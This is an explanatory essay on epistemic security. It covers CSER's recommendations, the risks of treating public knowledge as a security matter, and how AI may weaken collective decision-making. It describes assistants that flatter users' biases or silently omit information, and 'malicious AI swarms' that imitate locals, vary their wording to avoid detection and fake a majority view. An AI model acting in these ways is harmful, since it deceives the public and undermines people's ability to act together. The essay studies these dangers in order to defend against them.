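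CSER also proposes to "signal boost" information that is reliable and relevant to a decision. The technology has to boost this information more than other information, because helping every message travel further would also help the false ones. CSER suggests borrowing methods from professions that have long had to separate good claims from bad. Scientists repeat each other's experiments, journalists check facts, courts set thresholds for evidence, and analysts have procedures for quality assurance. Communities disagree about what makes information true and useful, and CSER accepts that any such tool has to work within and across them.

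The fourth recommendation is to find ways to monitor changes in how a society gets its information, so that it can quickly detect an attack during a crisis or a period of tension. CSER proposes watching new technologies and platforms, forecasting their effect on collective action, and tracking emerging claims and narratives that could undermine it.

The fifth recommendation is to build the capacity for systems mapping and red-teaming. The last part of the report explains how to do both, with examples from the workshops. The researchers discuss this recommendation at greatest length, and it is the one they had the most direct experience with.

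The remaining two recommendations concern experts. Journalists know how to check claims, and psychologists study how people choose information and form beliefs, but these experts are scattered across professions and often have little capacity to deal with threats to public knowledge. The researchers therefore recommend that governments get to know a varied group of them before a crisis and consult them during it. If a health ministry starts looking for an anthropologist only after the first attack on a clinic, it has lost months in which it could have learned why people were angry. The researchers also recommend funding multidisciplinary research groups and expert networks, including new programmes and institutions to train more specialists.

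### Why the researchers reject separate fixes

Alongside their seven recommendations, the researchers warn governments against tackling each threat separately with its own narrow remedy. A society usually has several connected problems at once, and a remedy for one can worsen another and have unplanned effects throughout the system. Separate fixes could therefore do more harm than good.

Certification shows how this might happen. It would directly lead some readers to choose better sources. But an outlet that failed to get a certificate could tell its audience that the authorities were trying to suppress it, and readers who already distrusted the authorities might become more loyal. Advertisers might also move their money to certified outlets. If a small town's only newspaper could not afford certification, the town might lose its local reporting, and a scheme intended to improve how people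 assess information would have reduced its production.

Fines for poor fact-checking could have a similar effect. A large broadcaster would hire more checkers, but a small investigative magazine might drop a true story about a powerful company because it couldn't afford the fine if it made a mistake. The policy would look successful if one counted only the errors it prevented, and nobody can count the stories that editors never ran.

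Some of these possibilities may turn out to be rare or small. The main difficulty with the researchers' advice is that a society's information system has no clear edge, so an analyst can always find another indirect effect to trace, and a government in the middle of an epidemic has to stop somewhere. The advice is more practical as a check on particular proposals. Before a ministry introduces a certificate, it can ask who would lose from it and what they would do next, then try the scheme in one region and see whether they do it. That would catch some of the worst side effects without requiring the ministry to trace every indirect effect, which nobody could do.

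### What a workshop can establish

An exercise of this kind can show that a chain of events is plausible, which helps people prepare. People who know how a newsroom, a laboratory or a ministry works can say whether each step could occur, and together they may find a chain that none of them would have found alone. NATO StratCom COE's *Enhancing Organisational Capability*, from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga that studies strategic communications, describes a comparable exercise in which a red team plays against a blue team. It concludes that such workshops are useful for assessing risks and planning for them, which doesn't require them to predict anything, and that local and regional bodies can run them as well as national ones.

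A workshop cannot show how likely the chain of events is. The participants choose the scenario, so its disastrous ending is little evidence of how often such disasters happen. A detailed story can also seem more probable than a vague one, although adding details cannot make it more probable. The chance that a hostile state spreads a rumour, a newspaper repeats it and the rumour then causes a run on a bank cannot be greater than the chance that the state spreads the rumour.

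CSER reports that several themes came up repeatedly as the group mapped the scenarios. This is some, but not very strong, evidence that the themes are general. The participants came because they were interested in misinformation, and they had helped to invent the crises in which they found it. Six scenarios written by bankers, nurses and local councillors might have shared other themes, such as staff shortages or a lack of money.

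Workshops also don't measure the size of an effect. A map of North Kivu could show that messages in the wrong language and anger about the election both discouraged people from accepting a vaccine, but not whether the language problem put off one family in a hundred or one in five. A ministry that can afford only one remedy needs to know that. Surveys like the one by Vinck and colleagues come closer to an answer, because they count how many people hold a belief and how many refuse a vaccine. A trial that introduced local-language messages in some districts before others would come closer still.

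The researchers presented their recommendations as areas where more research and resources would probably make a difference. CSER thought it unlikely that the report approached a solution to an "infodemic" (a flood of true and false information during an epidemic) like the one around COVID-19. The workshops are therefore a good reason to study certification or monitoring, but a poor one to introduce either nationally.

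### The objection to treating knowledge as a security matter

Two of the examples, penalties for falsehood and certificates for sources, require somebody to decide what is reliable. Calling the problem one of "security" makes it more likely that a government will decide, and that it will use unusual powers. Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars in Copenhagen call this process "securitisation". When leaders successfully present an issue as a threat to survival, the public may accept secrecy, speed and emergency measures that it would reject in ordinary politics. Such measures are sometimes necessary against an army, but they are more dangerous in public debate, where people need to be able to say that the government is wrong.

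Buzzell argues for a field he calls the ethics of cognitive security, which would examine how democratic states use their power against hostile information. He wants evidence, theory and ethics to inform that use together. His subject is narrower than the Cambridge concept of epistemic security, but his concern applies to any part of the 2020 report that would have a state punish, rank or monitor what people say.

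The pandemic gave an early example of what can go wrong. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven patients at his hospital had SARS, a severe respiratory disease that had caused an epidemic in 2003. A few days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. The patients actually had a new disease caused by a related virus, but his message was right in every way that mattered to his classmates. By the end of January China's highest court had publicly suggested that people might have protected themselves better if they had believed such "rumours".

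CSER lists the muzzling of important sources among the things that damaged trust during the pandemic, so its researchers were aware of this danger. The law they give as an example is also narrower than the rule the Wuhan police applied. It would penalise only people who knew that what they said was false, and Li believed what he wrote. Courts already deal with knowing falsehoods in fraud and perjury cases, so it is possible to apply such a law fairly. In an emergency, though, a police officer or an official usually makes the first decision, and a court may clear the speaker only after the warning has lost its value.

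Honest officials can also get facts wrong. CSER mentions the efficacy of face coverings as a subject of misinformation during the pandemic. In the spring of 2020 the World Health Organization advised that healthy people generally did not need to wear a mask, and in June it began to encourage masks where people could not keep their distance. A regulator who fined people in April for contradicting official advice would have fined many for recommending what became official advice two months later.

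Singapore has tried a milder measure. Under a 2019 law, a minister who considers a statement false can order the person who made it to publish a correction beside it. The original stays online, so readers can compare the two versions. The person can appeal to a court, but only after asking the minister to withdraw the order. This is much better than a prison sentence. However, the first order went to an opposition politician who had criticised investments by state-linked companies, and most of the other early ones went to opposition figures and critics of the government. Some of their statements may well have been false, but a minister has more reason to notice the errors of opponents than those of allies.

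Monitoring is less obviously coercive, but it raises the same worry. In January 2023 the British campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that government units set up to look for disinformation had recorded criticism of pandemic policy by members of parliament and academics. The government replied that the units followed trends and narratives in public material and did not track individuals. Even if that is accurate, "claims and narratives that could undermine collective action", in CSER's phrase, can include a well-founded argument against a lockdown, so an analyst who looks for them will also find the policy's critics.

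*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on AI and misinformation, focuses on what it calls knowledge intermediaries, who pass knowledge on to citizens. It argues that a centralised system of law and technology, which treats AI as a better intermediary than people, could harm the human ones. It favours a decentralised system in which human intermediaries contest each other's claims. On this view, an argument between two newspapers about whether masks work helps give the public good reason to trust either of them, and a single authority that settled the question early would remove that reason.

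### How far the report's answer goes

The report's definition provides part of a reply, because it concerns the processes that supply reliable information, not any particular set of beliefs. A certifier who followed this principle would check whether an outlet names its sources where it can, corrects its mistakes and asks an expert before publishing a health claim. The certifier could have done this in April 2020 without having an opinion on masks. An outlet that accurately reported the official advice would keep its certificate when the advice changed, and so would one that had carefully reported the doubts of scientists who disagreed.

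This advantage makes certification much safer than a list of approved facts, but certification still requires judgement. The proposed standard refers to "true and well-founded information", and someone has to decide how much checking is practicable for a village radio station. A government could also write procedural rules that its critics were bound to fail, for example by demanding official confirmation of every story about corruption.

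The researchers' other safeguard is to involve diverse communities and interest groups in judging what is reliable. This would have helped in North Kivu, where residents could have told the responders what was wrong with the burials long before a survey identified the problem. But the safeguard doesn't settle whose judgment prevails if a health ministry consults ten communities and seven disagree with it.

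This safeguard is also in tension with the report's diagnosis, which lists insular communities that reject challenges to their views among the weaknesses of modern societies. A government has to listen to communities that see things differently but be wary of those that have closed themselves off, and the two can look the same from outside. French colonial doctors might have described the people who feared their injections as an insular community, when those people had correctly noticed that the treatment was blinding some of them.

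The objection has little force against a network of experts, better training or a mapping exercise, because none of these gives anyone the power to silence a speaker. It has some force against certificates and signal boosting, but an independent body could run those with public criteria, and readers who disagreed could still read whatever they liked. Penalties are the hardest to defend. At a minimum, they would need a court ruling before any punishment, proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, and a requirement of serious harm. Monitoring would need a limit on what officials may record, and someone outside the government to check that they keep to it.

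The term "epistemic infrastructure", one of the report's keywords, might have avoided some of this trouble because it suggests maintenance more than defence. A ministry that thought of local newspapers and statistics offices as infrastructure would probably begin by asking whether they had enough money. But the word "security" had advantages for a group that worked with a defence laboratory. It brought in red-teaming and gave officials who deal with attacks a reason to pay attention to public knowledge. Seger discussed the possible negative consequences of securitising knowledge in a March 2024 interview on Futurized, a podcast about technology and the future.

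## How could AI weaken a society's ability to decide together?

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* lists four weaknesses that workshop participants kept finding in their imaginary crises: adversaries and blunderers can now interfere with public decisions more easily, abundant information leaves people with too little attention for each item, insular communities form quickly and reject outside claims, and new technologies make it harder to judge a source. Seger and her colleagues wrote this two years before ChatGPT appeared, when AI affected public knowledge mainly by ranking posts, targeting advertisements and faking recordings. AI systems can now also answer people's questions and run social media accounts, so each weakness can develop in more ways. Some of these ways require a person who wants to deceive, but many require only that companies and readers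 follow their ordinary interests.

### Cheaper interference

A propaganda campaign needs material, an audience that might believe it and enough staff to keep going. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posed as ordinary Americans online, paid people to write its posts. A language model can write thousands of versions of a post in different languages and tones for very little money. Seger warned in 2022 that propagandists can then use content recommendation systems to reach the people whose opinions are most likely to change. She added that a campaign about one danger, such as nuclear war, could distract decision-makers from another.

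Companies make fluent text cheap because translators, shops and students will pay for it. This unintentionally makes deliberate deception cheaper, because propagandists get the same low price.

Honest mistakes can also spread further. In The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), Seger, a co-author of the 2020 report, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who worries about side effects and makes a slightly alarmist remark in an interview. Social media users then turn the remark into a campaign against vaccination. An automatic summary that left out the researcher's caveats would make this more likely. In London in 2017, two men shouting on an Underground platform started a stampede among Christmas shoppers at Oxford Circus. The official terrorist threat level was "severe", and false reports of gunfire spread quickly on Twitter. Nobody planned the panic, and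 Seger notes that a planned one could do much more damage.

Making content cheaper to produce does not guarantee that it will influence people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content in 2016, and that the content had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Cheaper writing alone would not have put those posts in front of more people. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so its effect on votes is not the only measure of its success.

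### Attention spread thin

People complained about having too much to read long before computers existed. The Star's article quotes the Dominican friar Vincent of Beauvais, who in 1255 lamented "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". AI adds to the amount there is to read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI researchers, cites an estimate that about 9% of US news articles were partly or entirely written by AI.

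More information can do harm even if all of it is true. Suppose there are 100 items about a flood, one of which gives the evacuation route, and someone has time to read 20. If they choose at random, they have a one in five chance of finding the route. If the number of items grows to 1,000 and still only one gives the route, the chance falls to one in 50.

People rely on search engines and the programs that rank posts to choose what to read, and publishers compete to rank highly. Content that appeals to emotion or existing beliefs attracts attention whether or not it is true, so a dull, accurate notice is at a disadvantage. Somebody can create the glut on purpose, as Russian government supporters did with junk tweets in 2011, but it can also arise because it becomes cheaper for thousands of publishers to produce another article.

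### Communities that reject outside claims

People who are short of time give more attention to others who think as they do, and social media makes such people easy to find. A ranking program strengthens this habit if it promotes posts that praise users' own group or attack another because those posts keep users on the site longer. Seger explains that appeals to group identity hold people's attention and strengthen their commitment to a belief, but also make them more distrustful of outsiders. The program's designers may have no political aim, but a politician who knows how it works can still use it for political ends.

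A community may see outside claims every day and still reject them because its members distrust whoever makes them. More varied news would do little to persuade them. A correction from a health ministry might even confirm their suspicions, as it could have done in North Kivu.

AI assistants could add to the problem by adapting to each user. Marchal and colleagues worry that an assistant might leave out information it classes as too complex, distressing or irrelevant for its user. The user would end up in an "epistemic silo", with no contact with unfamiliar views and no way of noticing what was missing. The assistant might also flatter the user's biases, because most people enjoy agreement and developers have a commercial reason to build assistants that people enjoy.

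### Sources that are hard to judge

Few people have time to investigate a source, so they use shortcuts. They notice how many others believe a claim, whether those others belong to their own community, and whether the speaker sounds and looks honest. These shortcuts usually work quite well because an unreliable source finds it hard to gather a large following or to lie without hesitation.

AI makes such cues easier to fake. Automated accounts can make a claim look popular, and a synthetic voice does not falter when the words are false. Clumsy spelling used to give away many fraudulent emails, but a fraudster with a language model can now write emails as polished as a bank's. Fraudsters deceive deliberately, whereas the companies that improved the voices and the prose mostly intended them for audiobooks and office work.

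Convincing fakes can also reduce trust in honest sources. If half of all fraudulent emails look exactly like the bank's, customers have reason to doubt the bank's real emails too. The "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain by dismissing real recordings as fake, depends on the same kind of doubt.

### How false warnings disable true ones

A simple calculation shows how this doubt can stop people from acting. The figures are an illustration and do not describe any real town. Suppose that the town is in danger in 20 of every 100 weeks, and that a warning appears in 90% of the dangerous weeks. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of danger after a warning is

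ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

where p is the chance of danger before any warning (20%), h is the share of dangerous weeks that bring a warning (90%), and f is the share of safe weeks that bring a false one.

| | False warnings in 10% of safe weeks | False warnings in 50% of safe weeks |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings per 100 weeks | 18 | 18 |
| False warnings per 100 weeks | 8 | 40 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 69% | 31% |
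| Dangers that people respond to, if they act above 50% | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The true warnings are equally frequent and accurate in both columns. But in the right-hand column, people who act only when danger is more likely than not ignore every warning. They abruptly stop acting on warnings once false ones appear in more than 22.5% of safe weeks. Nobody in the town holds a false belief at this point. The residents have correctly judged that most warnings are wrong, but they can't tell which ones are right.

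The arithmetic is the same whoever issues the false warnings. They could come from hoaxers, from a chatbot that misreads a weather map, or from officials who warn too often because they fear blame. AI might increase their number just by making realistic alerts easy to produce.

A precaution is worth taking when the chance of danger is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If boiling water costs a tenth as much as the illness it prevents, a 31% chance of contamination is well above the 10% needed to justify boiling it. False warnings do the most harm when responding to them requires a large sacrifice, such as evacuating or closing a business.

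### Believing that others believe

Some precautions are worth taking only if other people take them too. Depositors who think their bank is sound may still withdraw their money if they expect everyone else to, as many may have done in Bulgaria in 2014. Tech Policy Press describes an imaginary case from the 2025 workshops in which customers cannot reach their bank records or the bank's helpline, their family chat groups fill with messages nobody can verify, and by evening the national financial system is close to collapse. Depositors in that situation need to know what other depositors think as well as whether the bank is solvent.

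Philosophers and economists use the term "common knowledge" for what the depositors lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes it from mutual knowledge, which is a fact that everyone in a group knows. The fact is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on. Suppose all the students in a class have heard that their teacher will be late, but each thinks nobody else has. If one of them says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the teacher, but they learn that their classmates also know.

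A well-known puzzle shows that this kind of information can change what people do. Ann and Ben are at a picnic, and both have sauce on their faces, but each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy ones wipe their faces. Both already knew that someone was messy, but Ann did not know that Ben knew, because if her own face were clean, he would have seen no sauce. After the announcement, she can reason that if her face were clean, Ben would have wiped his at the first ring. He does not, so she knows that she is messy too. Ben reasons the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

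*Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes Tunisia before the Arab Spring. The government made everyone support it in public, so people who hated it could not tell how many others felt the same. Hating it privately was not enough to bring them onto the streets. Facebook then let Tunisians tell each other what they thought, and when an incident set off a protest, they quickly organised mass demonstrations.

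Farrell and Schneier argue that democracies need a different kind of common knowledge. Citizens can disagree about taxes, and democracies benefit from these arguments, but citizens need to agree roughly on how elections work, whether votes count, and who the parties are and what they stand for. An attacker can damage a democracy by making people uncertain about these things. In their longer paper, *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), they call this "flooding" public debate and argue that democracies are vulnerable to it in ways that autocracies are not. An autocrat is safer when potential opponents cannot tell who would join them.

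Taken literally, common knowledge requires endless layers of knowing what others know, and philosophers dispute whether real people ever have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore also covers weaker versions, such as common belief. For most purposes, people need only be fairly confident that enough others will act. For example, a quarantine on a street might work only if two thirds of the households keep it. If 80% accept the reasons for it but each household thinks that only half of the others do, they may all decide that staying in is pointless.

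A siren or a national broadcast warns people of a danger and also lets them know that their neighbours have heard. If people came to rely on AI assistants instead, each person would read the warning alone, so everyone could receive the same correct warning without knowing whether anyone else had.

### Depending on AI for answers

Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to become "epistemic agents", which pursue goals without continuous human input, such as finding and checking information, and change what people can know. They worry that as AI systems produce more text than people can check, people will need AI to sort and summarise it, and will then depend on systems whose way of weighing conflicting sources is largely hidden from them.

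This could be harmful even if the answers were right. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between understanding why a claim is true and getting it from a source that is usually correct, as a language model can be. Hila argues that as models get better, people have less reason to understand things themselves, and so become worse at their duties as professionals and citizens. For example, an engineer who has always taken flood levels from an AI system may not notice when one of them is absurd.

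The obvious reply to Hila's argument is that people have never understood most of what they know. Patients trust doctors, and doctors trust the chemists who test their drugs. This has worked because someone in the chain understands the claim and can object if it is wrong. The argument is therefore much more worrying if experts also stop checking claims than if only the general public does. It is a philosophical argument, with no data on how many experts have stopped.

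**Uniform answers.** Many AI systems learn from overlapping data and have similar objectives. Marchal and colleagues fear that such systems could create "monocultures", in which most people gather information and frame problems in the same way. People who receive the same answer will find it easier to act together, but they will also make the same mistakes and may treat agreement between systems as extra evidence.

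In the imaginary town, when false warnings appear in 10% of safe weeks, one warning implies a 69% chance of danger and two independent warnings imply a 95% chance. If the second warning repeats the first, the chance is still 69%, but a resident who makes that error and counts them separately will think it is 95%. Three newspapers that consult the same AI model could mislead their readers in this way without publishing anything they knew to be false.

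Repetition can also make a false story look true. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent that includes an invented story about a company's collapse in a report on market sentiment. Other systems repeat the story from the report until it seems to have many sources. Nobody in this example intends to deceive the market. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network appears to use repetition deliberately, since it has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people read. Schroeder and colleagues infer that it mainly targets the programs that collect text to train language models.

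*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI risks, classes "epistemic erosion" as a systemic risk, which can develop without any single AI system behaving badly. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by a structural risk. Fixing one model's errors would not make the models independent of each other, and blocking the Pravda network would not stop AI systems from repeating each other's mistakes.

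### Simulated majorities

AI can also give people a false idea of what everyone else thinks. Schroeder and 21 colleagues describe how "malicious AI swarms" could do this. A swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, and that coordinate towards shared aims while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

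An operator might begin by mapping who talks to whom in a town's online groups. AI agents would then join under different names, use local slang and stay for months. When the operator wanted to spread a claim, the agents would raise it in groups that normally disagree, like each other's posts, and test which wording worked best. Older networks of automated accounts mostly copied the same message, so investigators could look for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm of agents that varies its wording and posting times is harder to spot.

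The operator wants to create what Schroeder and colleagues call a synthetic consensus. A crowd can judge better than an expert, but only if its members judge independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than one account. They may still have a thousand times the presence, though, because people look to their peers to see what is normal.

A swarm can do harm by misleading people about what others think, even if it doesn't change their own opinions. Households that accept the reasons for a quarantine might break it if they came to think most of their neighbours rejected it. Tunisia's rulers kept their opponents from learning about each other by controlling what people could say in public. A swarm might achieve something similar in an open society by drowning out the real majority.

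Exposing a swarm would not undo all the damage, and some attackers might welcome it. Once people know that many accounts are fake, they may dismiss real opponents as bots or leave public forums for private groups. According to Schroeder and colleagues, private groups can be safer and better informed but expose their members to fewer opposing views.

The operator's deception is deliberate, but platforms have mixed incentives to stop it. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising, but too many could drive real users away. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect platforms to limit swarms without eliminating them. Legal businesses also sell some of the tools. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst cite Doublespeed, a venture-funded company that offers to control thousands of social media accounts and make their activity look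 human.

It is less clear how much of this already exists. Marcus and colleagues also cite a Russia-linked operation that used AI to run 968 accounts posing as Americans on X. The US Department of Justice said it had disrupted the operation in July 2024. The case shows that one operator can run many AI-assisted identities, but a full swarm would also adapt and coordinate with little human help. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still treats swarms in October 2026 as a plausible near-future development whose full capabilities are emerging. Schroeder and colleagues also say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond.

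### How AI could help

The same abilities could make public knowledge more reliable. AI systems can gather evidence about a claim, trace where an image first appeared and compare a report with verified news, much faster than human fact-checkers. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI systems could be an "epistemic backstop" against deception by pointing out factual errors and bad arguments while a politician is speaking. They could also help a patient question a doctor's advice or a client look for a broker's conflict of interest.

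Even an imperfect checker could make warnings useful again. Suppose that false warnings appear in half of the town's safe weeks, and that an AI system filters out 80% of them but also wrongly removes 10% of the true ones. A warning that passes the filter then implies a 67% chance of danger, so people who act when the chance is above 50% would respond to warnings again. They would miss about two more dangers per 100 weeks than if they acted on every warning without the filter, but many fewer than if they ignored all warnings.

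This works only if people trust the checker to the right degree. *AI and the Future of Knowledge*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's summary of an event at which Seger spoke, mentions people who trust AI too much when they ask it to confirm a claim. Members of an insular community might instead trust it too little and reject both the checker and its owners.

Summaries could relieve the shortage of attention. An assistant might find the evacuation route among 1,000 items about a flood, or translate it into a language responders do not speak. In Butembo, a good translation of the Ebola messages into Kinande would have been useful, though AI systems tend to be weaker in languages with little written text. Summaries must also leave things out, so a developer who wants to avoid silos would need to let users see what was omitted.

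AI may be able to detect swarms from how accounts behave together, without judging whether their claims are true. That would avoid some of the problems with official fact-checking. But real protesters also post in sudden bursts about the same subject, and a badly designed detector could silence them. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that benevolent swarms could outargue malicious ones, because outrage often spreads better than civil argument and honest campaigners cannot pretend to be someone else.

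AI can also help groups find agreement. Marchal and colleagues suggest an AI "devil's advocate" that would present neglected evidence when a team agreed too quickly. In the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, participants write down their opinions on a question. A language model drafts possible group statements, and another model predicts how each participant would rank them. The participants criticise the statement with the best predicted ranking, and the system revises it. If the organisers then publish how many people endorsed the final version, participants learn what others accept. The count is informative only if each participant is a real person, which organisers can check more easily face to face than online.

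## Why would damaged public knowledge count as a catastrophic risk?

Researchers on catastrophic risk have much larger losses in mind than a bank run or an ignored flood warning. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission from CSER to the UK Parliament, describe a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a tenth of humanity or, on a lower standard, more than 10 million deaths. In an existential catastrophe, humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential for a good future. Confusion about facts would do neither of these things by itself, so the case for treating epistemic security as a catastrophic risk is indirect. It has three premises:

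1. Surviving a large threat requires people to act together in time.
2. They can do this only if enough of them hold sufficiently accurate and shared beliefs about the threat and the response.
3. AI can damage the processes that give them such beliefs.

If these claims are true, AI can make a catastrophe more likely even when the immediate cause is a virus or a war that involves no AI system.

The 2020 report, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, already relied on the second premise. In 2022 Seger added that the damage can begin before a crisis, because governments also need good information to notice a new threat.

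Avin and colleagues divide an extreme risk into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a way for the harm to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. Poor public knowledge contributes mainly to the third. They call the difficulty of taking informed collective action a "cross-cutting" vulnerability, and argue that technical fixes for single hazards do surprisingly little if such vulnerabilities remain.

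### Existential risk factors

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the term "existential risk factor" in *The Precipice* (2020) for a condition that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the usual example, a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war, but the countries fighting it could turn to weapons of mass destruction or develop worse ones.

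A risk factor can matter as much as a direct risk. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance of a dangerous engineered pandemic this century, and a 10% chance that people would fail to contain it. The chance of an uncontained pandemic is then 2%. If damaged public knowledge raises the chance of failure to 15%, the chance of an uncontained pandemic rises to 3%, the same increase as from a new, separate hazard with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If damaged public knowledge also hampered the response to a nuclear crisis, it would add to that risk too.

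In a September 2020 essay, Dafoe applied the idea to AI. He observed that people worried about existential risk often picture a single superintelligent system, because it is a new and concrete way for humans to lose all their power. He wanted them also to consider a world of many interacting AI systems, and to think of AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. These views draw attention to risk factors, which can deserve as much effort as more direct causes. He compared this to cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy.

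One of Dafoe's examples is public debate. He wrote that social media has arguably left political communities more polarised and less able to agree on facts, and that hostile states have tried to exploit this. If the most advanced democracies became worse at deliberating, they would be less likely to shape the development of advanced AI competently. AI could therefore weaken the debate needed to govern later, more powerful AI.

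The size of this effect depends on how much public debate influences AI development. If a few executives and officials make the important decisions, their understanding matters more than the public's. Voters can still affect what those people are allowed to do, but Dafoe's example is weaker in a country where voters have little say.

### Seger's threshold argument

An obvious objection is that people today are better informed than any earlier generation. Seger largely accepted this in 2022, writing that the world is more epistemically secure than ever in its access to good information. Scientists have learned how to prevent diseases that once killed huge numbers of people, and anyone with a phone can look up the results.

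In her 2023 paper, Seger argues that the "threshold level of epistemic security" is rising. This is the level a society needs to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces. She does not claim that epistemic security is in an especially dire state, or that the threats to it will get much worse.

Suppose a society's actual and required levels of epistemic security could each be scored from 0 to 100. If the actual level rises from 50 to 60 while the required level rises from 40 to 70, a margin of 10 becomes a shortfall of 10, even though citizens are better informed than before. If the actual level instead falls from 60 to 50 while the required level stays at 40, the society loses some of its margin but can still cope. We therefore can't judge whether a society is in danger from the growth of science or a rising count of fake videos, because neither measures how much epistemic security it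 needs.

Epidemiology offers a case in which part of the threshold can be calculated. Suppose each infected person would pass a disease to *R* others if nobody were immune. In the simplest model, a fully effective vaccine stops the disease from spreading once the share of people who have had it exceeds

1 − 1/*R*

To stop a disease with an *R* of 5 from spreading, 80% of people must be immune. For a disease with an *R* of 15, roughly as contagious as measles, the share is 93%. A country where 85% of people would accept a vaccine could stop the first disease but not the second, even if nobody's trust or knowledge had changed.

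The threshold could also rise for reasons other than greater contagiousness. A faster threat leaves less time to correct a false rumour. A threat that crosses borders may require agreement between governments that distrust each other. If the first failure could be fatal, people cannot learn from it. The Consilience Project's *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century* adds that science, media, economics and war are becoming more complex faster than people can learn to understand them. But more complexity does not always require more public understanding, since airline passengers, for example, need only trust that someone competent has inspected the aircraft.

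Technology can also lower the threshold. In the campaign that eradicated smallpox, health workers learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, so they did not need to persuade whole populations. A better vaccine also lowers the threshold. Stopping a disease with an *R* of 5 takes 89% coverage with a vaccine that works in 90% of people, but 80% with a perfect one. The threshold may well be rising for engineered pandemics and advanced AI, but this needs to be argued separately for each threat.

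Measuring either level for a whole society is much harder. Seger presented her paper at a conference organised by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), whose *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* reports that she identified three features of epistemic security: how accessible information is, how safe the information environment is, and how sensitive people are to the information they receive. The internet has probably improved access while making the environment less safe. Anyone combining these changes into one score would have to decide how much weight to give each.

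Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face the same difficulty in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they define a gap as what AI systems can do minus people's capacity to control them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only conceptual shorthand. They also note that control may still be adequate as the gap widens, because people may have started with more capacity than they needed.

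Seger's argument is most useful when applied to a specific crisis. For example, a health ministry could estimate how many people would need to accept a vaccine and survey how many would. It should do this in advance, because if officials infer the threshold only after a response has failed, they can blame any failure on poor epistemic security and no evidence could prove them wrong.

### From risk factor to slow collapse

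Other researchers have connected AI's effects on society with the largest risks, but their claims differ in strength. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), by Jess Whittlestone and Sam Clarke, is the most cautious. It discusses false and manipulative content as part of the problem of concentrated power, because groups could use such content to gain and keep influence. It describes the harm at the time as fairly contained but warns that better language models could change this.

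Whittlestone and Clarke also list ways AI could help societies solve problems, such as predicting how an epidemic will spread or using aerial images to guide disaster relief. They point out that AI's effects are hard to separate from those of other technologies and social changes. Together, these points are the best objection to the premise that AI erodes shared and accurate belief. AI can do some damage, but it may also do enough good to outweigh it.

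Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen go further and hypothesize that effects of AI which researchers have already documented can make known existential risks more likely, even without any system as capable as a human. They focus on information security and on power relations between states, companies and citizens. For example, some Americans justify a race to build AI by assuming that China would use it to create a dystopia. Whether or not this assumption is right, it could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to neglect safety, which would increase the danger to everyone.

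The paper deliberately leaves AI's benefits aside, so it cannot show that AI raises existential risk on balance. One reply is that benefits and harms may not cancel out if they affect different stages of a response. Suppose AI helps scientists detect 95% of outbreaks in time, up from 80%, but the chance that the public acts on a warning falls from 60% to 45%. The chance that an outbreak is both detected and acted on then falls from 48% to about 43%. With a small enough loss of trust, it would have risen. One therefore cannot simply count AI's scientific achievements against its harms, but the reply does not establish which effect is larger.

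The strongest version of the idea is in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), who distinguishes between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. This fits Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller AI-related disruptions build up and weaken institutions, markets and trust. A modest shock can then cause failures that spread from one weakened system to another until civilisation collapses and cannot recover.

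In the risk-factor argument, damaged public knowledge makes some other great danger, such as a pandemic, more likely to end in catastrophe. It has a larger role in Kasirzadeh's account, where the final shock may be small and the accumulated damage explains most of the outcome. Preventing one shock would do little good if another could easily take its place.

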